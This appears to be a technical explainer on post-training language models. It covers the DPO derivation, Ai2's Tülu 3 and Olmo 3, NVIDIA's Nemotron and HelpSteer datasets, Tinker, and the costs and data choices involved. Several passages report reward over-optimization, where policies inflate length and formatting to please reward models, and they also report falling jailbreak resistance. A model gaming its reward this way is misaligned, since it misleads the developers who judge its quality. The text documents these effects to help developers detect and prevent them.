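exp means e raised to the power in brackets. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a smaller β makes that growth faster.

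To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of the formula for π\*, solve it for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes the average of

β ln Z(x) − β ln( π(y | x) / π\*(y | x) ).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term averages to β times the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The objective is therefore largest when π equals π\*.

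The second step turns the formula around to give the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β ln( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x).

The rewards could be calculated from the best policy, except for Z(x), which is impractical to calculate because it sums over every possible answer. Preference data doesn't require it, however. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

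For example, suppose only two answers are possible, the starting model gives A 60% and B 40%, their rewards are 1 and 2, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by e raised to the answer's reward gives 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63 and 0.4 × e² = 2.96. These add up to Z = 4.59, so the best policy gives A 35.6% and B 64.4%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are ln(0.356/0.6) = −0.52 for A and ln(0.644/0.4) = 0.48 for B. Each equals the answer's reward minus ln Z, which is 1.52, so they differ by 1, as the rewards do.

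The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π\* and adjusts it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. With w as the preferred answer and l as the rejected one, training minimizes

loss = − average of ln σ( β ln( π(w | x) / π₀(w | x) ) − β ln( π(l | x) / π₀(l | x) ) ).

InstructGPT trained its reward model with this same loss, but here the score is β times the logarithm of a probability ratio. A developer can run the training much like SFT, on a fixed set of preference pairs, without generating any text from the policy.

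In the earlier example, a customer wants ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A labeller prefers answer A, with five specific suggestions, to answer B, with three vague ones, and β is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. At the start the policy is identical to π₀, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers A is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the logarithm of A's probability from −60 to −55 and lowers B's from −50 to −58, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3, the predicted chance rises to 79%, and the loss falls to 0.24. The strength of each update is proportional to the chance that the model still assigns to the wrong choice, which has dropped from 50% to 21%, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less and less effect.

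The loss depends only on the gap between the answers. If A had instead fallen from −60 to −62 and B from −50 to −65, the loss would again be 0.24, although the policy would be less likely to write A than before training. Some developers add a term that keeps up the probability of the preferred answers, as Yuan did in the experiment on company filings.

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty have the same optimal solution, but not that both reach it from a limited number of preference pairs. PPO's reward model scores the answers the policy generates during training, while DPO learns only from the answers in a fixed dataset. If those answers are very different from the policy's own, DPO may learn little from them.

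### Tülu's prompts and preference pairs

Ai2 collected its prompts mostly from public datasets, including 100,000 from WildChat, a record of real conversations with chatbots. To fill gaps in mathematics, coding and exact instruction following, it had GPT-4o invent problems from the point of view of about 250,000 fictional people, such as a machine learning researcher. The SFT set has 939,344 prompts. Ai2 kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them, and otherwise mostly had GPT-4o write new ones.

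The team also removed training prompts that overlapped with its tests, including 11.3% of one public mathematics dataset. Chance can produce false gains too. When Ai2 ran SFT on the 70B model three times, changing only the random seed, the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

Lambert and colleagues adapted UltraFeedback's procedure to build the preference pairs. Four models, drawn at random from a larger pool, answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average was marked as preferred, and a random lower-rated answer as rejected. In some pairs, one answer came from Tülu's own SFT model, which made the data partly on-policy. The final mix had 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model.

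Ai2's experiments with this mix give other developers some guidance:

- Including the SFT model's own answers gave better results than using only other models' answers, which fits the findings of Chen and colleagues on forgetting.
- New prompts were worth more than new pairs. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining the same answers brought no average gain.
- Ai2's mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8B model and 3.3 on the 70B model. The researchers suspect that the larger model had less to learn from UltraFeedback because weaker models had written most of its answers.

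Ai2 built some pairs without a judge. It took a request with exact conditions, had GPT-4o rewrite it with one condition relaxed, and used the answer to the rewritten request as the rejected answer to the original. If the request was for exactly three paragraphs, the rejected answer might have five. Nearly 20,000 such pairs made the model better at following exact instructions. Similar sets for mathematics and code didn't improve those skills and slightly lowered the average score.

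The team used length-normalized DPO, which divides each logarithm in the loss by the number of tokens in the answer. This is meant to counter the tendency of people and language models to prefer longer answers.

### Rewards that a program can check

The final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from the Tülu 3 work. It keeps PPO and the KL penalty but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For example, a question might ask how much a startup spent on software over two years if it spent $8,000 in the first and half as much in the second. The program finds the last number in the model's answer and gives a reward of 10 if it is 12,000 and 0 if it isn't. This stage doesn't use human preferences, so it is not RLHF in the strict sense.

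Ai2 used 29,946 prompts of this kind. About half were math problems from the training sets of two standard tests, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The rest were requests with conditions that a program can verify, such as a required number of words or paragraphs. Adding a reward model's score to the check gave noisier results than the check alone, but a reward model was still useful as the starting point for the value function.

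A reliable check doesn't prevent over-optimization. Some runs on the 8B model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the released version, but usually did worse on other tests. The average score also tended to fall as the policy moved further from its starting model. The team therefore evaluated the 8B model every 100 training steps and released a version from before the end of training.

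### What each stage added

The scores below are averages over the same 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction-following, chat and safety. The GPU-hours are for the final runs on H100 chips.

| Stage | Training data | 8B: GPU-hours | 8B: score | 70B: GPU-hours | 70B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts with answers | 192 | 60.6 | 3,200 | 72.6 |
| DPO | 271,409 pairs (8B), 334,302 pairs (70B) | 80 | 64.7 | 1,216 | 76.2 |
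| Verifiable rewards | 29,946 prompts | 520 | 65.1 | 2,880 | 76.2 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the 8B runs cost about $1,700, including an additional 72 GPU-hours for the reward model, and the 70B runs cost about $14,600. DPO took the least computation of the three stages and brought nearly all of the improvement after SFT. On a similar set of 10 tests, the 405B model scored 77.5 after SFT, 79.6 after DPO and 80.7 after the last stage. The last stage helped more here than on the smaller models, raising the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3.

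The average gain combines very different results on individual tests. On the 8B model, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answers to everyday requests, from 12.4 to 33.5. That test accounts for more than two fifths of DPO's total gain, and GPT-4o had labelled the preference pairs, so some of the improvement may come from matching the preferences of OpenAI's models. But DPO also raised scores on two tests whose answers are either right or wrong, MATH (from 31.5 to 42.0) and GSM8K (from 76.2 to 84.3).

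The 8B model's average score on the safety tests fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end of training. Most of the drop came from tests of whether the model could be tricked into giving harmful answers. In one of them, it resisted 88.3% of the attempts after SFT but only 62.0% at the end. Its final safety average was still above the 75.2 scored by Meta's instruct model.

Ai2 chose its data and settings by looking at these 12 tests, so some of the progress could be an artefact of that choice. The team had therefore set aside other tests until the end. The 8B model's average on five of these also rose with each stage, from 29.9 after SFT to 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after the last stage. Its ability to follow conditions in a request transferred badly. The model met all the conditions in 82.4% of the requests in IFEval, whose types of condition Ai2 had trained on, but in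 only 24.3% of a new set with different types.

Tülu 3 beat Meta's instruct models on the 12 development tests, by 65.1 to 62.9 at 8B and 76.2 to 74.1 at 70B, but Meta's models were ahead on the full set of seven unseen tests, by 36.4 to 34.2 and 51.3 to 47.2. Meta may have used some of those unseen tests during development, which Ai2 cannot check. Even so, a developer who only wants a good general assistant gains little by repeating the model maker's work.

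The published stages are more useful to someone who wants to change one part of the recipe. A developer could download the 8B SFT checkpoint, add their own preference pairs to Ai2's, and rerun DPO for about $160. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 applied the recipe to its own OLMo 2 base models, so the recipe isn't limited to Llama.

### DPO or PPO?

Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO in all three of their tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the most tightly controlled task, GPT-2 models continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced the labeller, so the researchers could measure the true reward instead of estimating it. DPO controlled the sentiment better than PPO. The researchers were testing their own method, and their tasks were much narrower than those of a general assistant.

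Both methods looked worse in Ai2's first trial, which started from an early SFT model with an average score of 55.7. Ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback lowered that to 55.2, and two PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5. Length-normalized DPO scored between 46.8 and 57.3 across six settings. Ai2 tried only two settings for PPO, so the 57.3 doesn't prove that length-normalized DPO is the better algorithm. The trial does show that preference tuning can easily leave a model worse than SFT did.

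Ai2 later trained a reward model on one of its DPO mixes and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much computation. Lambert and colleagues trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and say that PPO might have done better with more work. That work would also cost money, so DPO is still the more practical choice for a developer with a small budget.

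The team also tried online DPO, in which the policy generates new response pairs during training and a reward model labels them. On math benchmarks, it produced little or no gain on GSM8K and lowered the MATH score. Fresh on-policy data alone is evidently not enough to improve DPO.

Most of the more recent releases use both DPO and reinforcement learning, so they are better evidence of how to combine the two than of which is better. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 went through DPO and then reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the training stages of Apertus 1.5, an open model from Switzerland, with reinforcement learning before DPO. Olmo 3's scores suggest that the order may matter.

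### Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 a year after Tülu 3. Its post-training has the same three stages, but the main model, Olmo 3 Think, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its SFT set has about 2.3 million examples, most of them mathematics and code with reasoning from two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

Ettinger and colleagues found that after that much imitation, further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open-weight model, made Olmo worse. When they paired the same kind of answers with deliberately poorer ones and used DPO, the model improved on many tests. Their explanation is that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. This is encouraging for developers who have no access to a model much better than their own, because bad answers are easy to produce.

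These are the scores of the 32B model as training went on:

| Test | SFT | DPO | First release | After 21 more days of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

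DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points, but the whole gain had disappeared by the end of reinforcement learning. All the other scores in the table finished well above their levels after DPO. A developer who cares mainly about how much people like the answers might reasonably put preference tuning last, though only a run with the order reversed would show whether this preserves the gain.

The extra 21 days on 224 H100 chips took about 113,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $226,000, roughly 39 times the cost of the last stage of the 70B Tülu model. The researchers stopped because they ran out of computing time, although scores were still rising.

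### AI feedback in place of people

The preference data for the 8B Tülu 3 model covers about 250,000 prompts, not counting the pairs made by relaxing a condition. GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt on four qualities, for a total of about 4 million ratings. If each request covered all four answers for one quality and used 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, at $1.25 and $5 per million tokens respectively, the ratings would cost about $4,000. Even if people did the faster task of picking the better of two answers for each prompt, they would need more than 8,000 hours at two minutes a pair.

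There is some evidence that language models judge about as consistently as people do. For one of its new tests, Ai2 compared an automatic grading procedure, which relied mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, with human judgements of the same pairs of answers. The procedure agreed with the people 69.4% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 67% of the time. For most types of request, the procedure had a human-written reference answer, which a model labelling new training data normally lacks.

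An AI judge can agree with human raters on average and still be biased. Contractors have different tastes, so some of their errors cancel out, but a single judge can favor longer responses, or ones in its own style, in all 4 million ratings, and training will then reinforce that bias. Teacher models pass on other traits too. Ai2 had to filter Olmo 3's training examples to remove mentions of other AI companies and Chinese political values in the reasoning. An AI judge also has no information about a particular firm's customers beyond what is in its instructions. Before relying on one, a developer should have a few experts label perhaps 200 pairs and check how often the judge agrees with them.

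OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. Tülu's SFT data includes answers by GPT-4o and programs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a company that downloads it has to consider those terms as well as the dataset's licence. A general chatbot is more likely to count as a competitor than a tool that sorts one company's invoices, but many products fall in between, and a developer who plans to sell such a product should get legal advice.

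Using an open-weight judge is one way around these restrictions, with little loss of quality. Ai2 had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The average score was 57.3 with GPT-4o's labels, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B's, and 56.6 with those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B. Open-weight models have their own licences, which may also set conditions on what users do with the outputs.

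The prompts need checking as well. Ai2 left out ShareGPT, a popular collection of ChatGPT conversations, because the people who shared them had not agreed to their use for training. It also dropped HelpSteer2, a respected preference dataset, because it contained ShareGPT prompts.

### Specialists and the growing scale of post-training

The leading recipes changed again in 2026. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk given at Cornell University on November 20, Lambert (2026) describes multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A developer first gives one model a general round of SFT, then trains separate copies to specialize in fields such as mathematics or coding, using SFT and reinforcement learning much as in the older recipes. Finally, a single student model learns from all the specialists. The student writes its own answers, and at each token the specialist in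 the relevant field provides the probabilities it would have given the alternatives. This guidance is far more detailed than one score for a whole answer. The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the method with its model MiMo-V2-Flash, and Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that have used it since.

Training half a dozen specialists takes more computation than training one assistant, and the tasks have also become longer. Lambert presents figures from Microsoft AI in which the median attempt at a problem during reinforcement learning took 2 minutes for instruction following, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. Language models often have to grade the results as well. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training rose from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of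 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%.

Lambert, lead author of the Tülu 3 report, now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for post-training research. He concludes that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible, much as pre-training was at the beginning of 2023, and thinks the problem is solvable with enough funding. He has an interest in saying so because he raises money for such research, but the cost of Olmo 3's last 21 days also supports his conclusion about access.

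Because of this, most developers can't build a general model that competes with the best closed ones, especially at software work and other tasks that take hours. In 2024, Tülu 3 could match GPT-4o mini with a few thousand GPU-hours of final runs. A team trying to match today's leading models the same way would also need the long tasks, the graders and the specialists.

Narrower goals are much less affected. Making an 8B model answer in a house style, follow a fixed format or handle one profession's questions doesn't take more computation just because OpenAI now uses more. The specialists in the new method are themselves trained with the older recipe, and a small developer can build one and skip the merging. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert describes efficient models for specialized domains as an increasingly central product of companies that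 work with open models.

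## Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B: paying people for preference data

In October 2024, NVIDIA released Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. Whereas Tülu 3 started from a base model and took its preferences from GPT-4o, NVIDIA started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences, and tuned it again on comparisons that it paid people to make. That makes the model a good test of whether RLHF can still improve a model that has already been through it. NVIDIA also published the data as part of a series called HelpSteer.

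### Two answers, at least three judges

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took more than 95% of the prompts for *HelpSteer2* from ShareGPT, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Ai2 left out of Tülu 3 over concerns about consent. They deleted ChatGPT's replies to avoid licensing problems. They also removed prompts that were not in English or contained code, since their annotators weren't qualified to judge those, and sampled evenly from about 1,000 topics. Two different sources then answered each prompt. NVIDIA's own models wrote 86% of the answers, the open-weight model Mixtral wrote 8%, and people wrote the other 6%.

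NVIDIA hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI. They scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people scored every answer, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), published a few months after the scores, added direct comparisons of the two answers. Annotators chose the better answer in each pair, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in writing. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie, because NVIDIA wanted them to look closely at small differences. In one example from the annotation guidelines, the prompt asks for four ways to increase oxygen emissions, listed with lower-case letters starting from d. One answer uses capital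 letters and recommends exercise, which consumes oxygen, so the other counts as much better.

### Measuring and discarding disagreement

To measure agreement, the team turned each comparison into a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and calculated a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

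A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Squaring the gaps makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. The raw comparisons had a kappa of 0.489, so disagreement was about half of what chance would produce.

Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs in which even those differed by more than two points. Scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so that pair would be dropped. The team averaged and rounded the remaining scores and set aside the 22% of pairs that came out at zero, which left 7,118 pairs with a kappa of 0.878.

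Kappa would have risen after this filtering whether or not the remaining labels were right, so tests on the reward model are better evidence that the filtering helped. On RewardBench, where a reward model picks the better of two answers, a model trained on the filtered data was right 93.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 92.7% when the team kept the pairs with wide disagreement, and to 92.3% when they also used every annotation instead of the closest three. These differences are small and could partly be due to luck, because the team used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model.

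Some of the discarded pairs may have reflected differences in taste rather than mistakes. A developer whose customers want different things should read a sample of such pairs before throwing them out.

Agreement also improved during the project, with kappa for the helpfulness scores rising from 0.465 to 0.706 before the final filtering. NVIDIA clarified its instructions for awkward cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. Scale AI had people review each annotation at least twice and removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. In total, the two companies discarded about half of all annotations.

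InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. If every pair has a right answer and labellers make mistakes independently, that rate of agreement implies that each labeller is right about 84% of the time and a majority of three would be right about 93% of the time. By this rough estimate, using three labellers instead of one triples the cost and cuts the share of wrong labels from 16% to 7%. The same money could buy single labels for three times as many pairs, and NVIDIA's filtering tests don't show which is better.

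### The reward model and REINFORCE

NVIDIA built its reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct too. It first trained the model to predict the helpfulness scores, then trained it on the comparisons using InstructGPT's reward-model loss, with the loss multiplied by two when one response was rated "better" and by three when it was rated "much better". Either training method alone gave about 93% on RewardBench, and the combination gave 93.7%. Moving the weights further in the direction the comparison training had taken them raised the score to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 models on the leaderboard at the time. The unmodified Llama, prompted to act as a judge, scored 84.0%.

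For reinforcement learning, the team used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that is simpler than PPO. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. If the rewards are 3, 1, 1 and −1, the advantages are 2.67, 0, 0 and −2.67. Training then increases the average of

advantage × ln π(y | x),

which makes the best of these four answers more probable and the worst less probable. The rewards include a KL penalty, with β at 0.01. REINFORCE needs no value function, so there is one less large network to run. It also suits this kind of reward model, whose scores mean something only beside the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

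NVIDIA also tried DPO and PPO. GPT-4 Turbo graded all three tests below. Arena Hard consists of 500 difficult requests from real users, and its score is the share of comparisons a model wins against an older version of GPT-4.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena Hard | Characters per answer (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
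| DPO (best version) | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE (the released model) | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 8.74 | 57.5 | 79.3 | 1,752 |

REINFORCE did much better than PPO, even though the team tried more settings for PPO. They suspect that PPO's value function gave biased and unstable estimates. The MT-Bench scores are somewhat inflated because the team also used that test to choose which version of each model to keep.

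### How much of the gain is style?

On tests with right and wrong answers, the tuned model was about as good as the original. It scored 82.4 on general knowledge (up from 82.2), 90.9 on school mathematics (down from 91.6) and 83.5 on coding (up from 80.5). When ID0M asked in *Metrics compared to 3.1-70b Instruct by Meta*, a discussion on the model's page, whether Meta's model was better, the developers replied that they expected people to prefer the tuned model's answers but did not expect it to improve at mathematics or coding.

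The answers did become 27% longer. AlpacaEval adjusts its score for length, so length alone can't explain the gain in that score, but it doesn't adjust for headings, bold text or lists. Extra length can also improve an answer. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", the original Llama answered two, while the tuned model listed the letters one by one and correctly counted three.

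User votes suggest that style helped the model a good deal. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct*, the model's information page, reports that it ranked 9th in late October 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Its rank fell to 26th with style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting introduced in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The drop means that style helped this model more than it helped many of its competitors, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement over Meta's Llama came from style.

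The reward model had a weakness that fits this pattern. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later tested it on RM-Bench, a newer benchmark that varies the style of answers separately from their correctness. When the worse answer was longer or had more formatting, the reward model chose the right one only 48% of the time, slightly below chance.

### HelpSteer3 and answers three times as long

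NVIDIA released HelpSteer3-Preference in March 2025. It has 40,476 comparisons between pairs of answers, including subsets for science, code and 13 languages other than English. The answers came from 17 models whose licences or agreements allowed commercial use. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged them. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the other languages. They could use search engines but not chatbots. Three to five people judged each pair, and NVIDIA again kept the closest three scores.

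The team trained one reward model on the English data and another on the rest, which they call the multilingual data. They then used each one, along with the older Nemotron reward model, to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the same form of REINFORCE.

| Reward model | Arena Hard | Characters per answer (Arena Hard) | Headings per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original Llama 3.3) | 62.4 | 3,020 | 0.6 |
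| HelpSteer3, English | 87.0 | 10,203 | 9.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 69.8 | 2,946 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron, from HelpSteer2 | 80.7 | 3,558 | 2.5 |

When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music in plain text, the model tuned with the English reward model also explained the notation, recommended software and gave tips on composing. Wang and colleagues think a beginner might appreciate this, but many people would just want the tune.

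This is a clear case of over-optimization. In the English data, the preferred answers were only 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones, but the reward model learned this tendency and the policy took it far beyond anything in the data. This happened even though the guidelines told annotators to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. In the multilingual data, the difference was under 4%, and the policy's answers stayed the same length.

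Training with the multilingual reward model raised the Arena Hard score by 7.4 points without making answers longer, compared with 24.6 points for the English reward model. This suggests that much of the larger gain came from presentation, though the comparison can't precisely separate substance from style because the two reward models differ in more than how they score length. A developer can guard against rewarding presentation over substance with fairly little effort by comparing the length and formatting of preferred and rejected answers before training, and by tracking both during training.

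The choice of vendor may affect the labels too. Scale AI's annotators, who judged the English data, often called one answer clearly better, while those from Translated, which handled the other languages, mostly saw slight differences. NVIDIA suggests that the companies train their annotators differently, although the multilingual prompts may simply have been easier.

### How many comparisons are enough?

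Meta bought far more data for its earlier Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports more than a million comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. HelpSteer2-Preference is less than 1% of that size. Meta was building a general assistant, including its safety behaviour, from a base model, and it collected new comparisons as the model changed. Comparisons also became less informative over time, because annotators increasingly faced two answers of nearly equal quality.

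Data quality often matters more than quantity. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on several datasets, starting each from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. The model trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs, scored 88.8% on RewardBench. The one trained on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with more than 160,000 pairs, scored 73.9%. The answers in HH-RLHF also came from weaker, older models, and its annotators worked with less quality control.

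HelpSteer3 allows a closer comparison, because the same team collected all of it under similar rules. A reward model trained on only the 4,918 science pairs scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, and one trained on all 40,476 pairs scored 78.5%. The two models tied on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognize correct answers. A model trained on only the 8,063 multilingual pairs did better than the one trained on the full set on both tests. Eight times as much data brought no measurable benefit here, though the tests cover only some of what people want from an assistant.

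More recently, Yao, Li and colleagues varied the quantity and quality of labels for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral instruct model (*Less Data, Better Alignment*, 2026). The labels came from AI judges, so the numbers may not carry over to human labels. The model scored 7.41 on MT-Bench before this training, 7.24 after training on 4,297 loosely filtered answers, and 7.20 after training on a random 1,871 of them. A stricter filter, which required the judges to agree, also left 1,871 answers, but training on those raised the score to 7.50. The strictly filtered set did not improve the MT-Bench score of the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

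For a developer who starts from a good instruct model, I think a few thousand comparisons are about right for one narrow behaviour and 5,000 to 10,000 for general helpfulness. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 to change GPT-2's writing style, and NVIDIA used 7,118 to change a model that Meta had already tuned. Neither number is a proven minimum. The safest approach is to buy labels in batches, train a reward model after each, and stop when its accuracy on held-out comparisons levels off. The held-out set shouldn't be too small, because even with 350 pairs and accuracy around 70%, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points.

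### What the labels cost

The cost of human labels is

pairs × judges per pair × minutes per judgement ÷ 60 × hourly pay.

A developer who wants 3,000 usable comparisons would need to collect about 4,300 at NVIDIA's rate, which kept about 70% of HelpSteer2 pairs after dropping disagreements and ties. The average HelpSteer2 prompt and its two answers contain some 600 words, which take two to three minutes to read. Checking a fact or two and writing a sentence of explanation might bring each judgement to six minutes. With three judges per pair, the judging would take 4,300 × 3 × 6 ÷ 60 = 1,290 hours.

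Scale AI sets pay by skill and the local cost of living, according to NVIDIA's papers, which give no hourly figures. If general annotators cost $20 an hour, including the vendor's fee, the labels would cost $25,800; with specialists at $60 an hour, the labels would cost $77,400. Careful work can also take longer than six minutes. HelpSteer3's annotators had to compare the answers and write at least 50 words about each, and the conversations they read were several times longer.

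Computation is cheap by comparison. The final runs for NVIDIA's reward model and for REINFORCE took about 770 GPU-hours, or about $1,500 at $2 an hour. Trying different settings adds to that, but paying people would probably remain the largest expense. A developer should therefore start with a pilot of perhaps 300 pairs, which costs about $1,800 at the general rate. If three judges given the same instructions can't agree on those pairs, the instructions need revising before anyone labels thousands more.

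### What a developer can reuse

Several public datasets of human preferences allow commercial use:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Licence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Paid annotators, including specialists | CC-BY-4.0 | English data favours long answers |
| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators | CC-BY-4.0 | English only, no code |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | MIT | Answers from older, weaker models |
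| Open Assistant | Volunteers | Apache 2.0 | Uneven quality |

CC-BY-4.0 requires users to credit the source. UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels may limit its commercial use. A developer who shares Ai2's concern about ShareGPT could use only the general and science parts of HelpSteer3. The 23,556 prompts in those parts come from WildChat, which Ai2 published.

Open reward models can save even more work. NVIDIA trained the Nemotron reward model only on CC-BY-4.0 data, according to *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences*, and the model is available under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence. In the Llama 3.3 experiment, training with this reward model raised the Arena Hard score by 18 points and made answers 18% longer. That run took about 1,600 GPU-hours, or $3,200, and needed no new labels. A developer can also skip training and use the finished Nemotron model, which NVIDIA's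 *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-instruct* describes as ready for commercial use, subject to Meta's terms.

Public data won't help much where the product differs from a general assistant. HelpSteer3's annotators skipped unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset is little use for a health or legal service, and a model can't learn from it when to refuse. It contains no code questions in languages other than English. It also can't represent a company's house style or the mistakes a newer model makes.

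In those cases the developer needs its own comparisons, ideally between answers from the model it plans to tune. AI feedback is cheaper, and a developer with many users can infer some preferences from their behavior. The developer needs to check a public reward model against the judgments of a few experts, just as it would an AI judge. If the model's rankings often differ from theirs, or it gives the longer answer the higher score, training against it will make the product worse.

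## Tinker: a small RLHF run on a rented service

Tinker is a hosted service for tuning open-weight models. The developer writes a Python program that can run on an ordinary laptop, and Thinking Machines, the company behind Tinker, does the training on its own GPUs. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, leads the company, which focuses on customization rather than beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker became generally available in December 2025.

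InstructGPT, Tülu 3 and Nemotron were trained on large numbers of chips by engineers who knew how to run them. Tinker's customers don't need their own chips or engineers to run them. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation*, the developer supplies the data, the loss function and the training loop. The service provides separate commands for working out how each parameter should change, making the change, and generating text. The developer can download the finished weights and use them elsewhere.

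Thinking Machines' *Full RLHF Pipeline*, a public tutorial, applies all three stages of InstructGPT's method to Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open-weight base model with 9 billion parameters from Alibaba.

### The three stages

In the SFT stage, the model imitates answers from No Robots, a set of about 10,000 instructions with human-written answers. It processes 256 examples at a time (the batch size), and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is 2 × 10⁻⁴. The loss on held-out examples falls from about 1.99 to 1.92 in 20 steps. This is a small change, raising the typical probability the model gives to the next token of a human answer from 13.7% to 14.7%.

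The preference model starts as another copy of the base model and is trained on HHH, Anthropic's comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Judging by its size of about 161,000 comparisons (roughly 630 batches of 256), HHH appears to be the tutorial's name for HH-RLHF, the older dataset that did poorly in NVIDIA's tests. The model takes the prompt and both answers together and predicts a single letter, A or B, for the better answer, whereas InstructGPT's reward model scored one answer at a time.

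For reinforcement learning, the SFT model writes four answers to each HHH prompt, each up to 1,024 tokens long. The preference model compares every pair twice, once in each order, in case it favours whichever answer comes first. That makes 12 judgements per prompt. An answer's reward depends on the fraction of its comparisons it wins.

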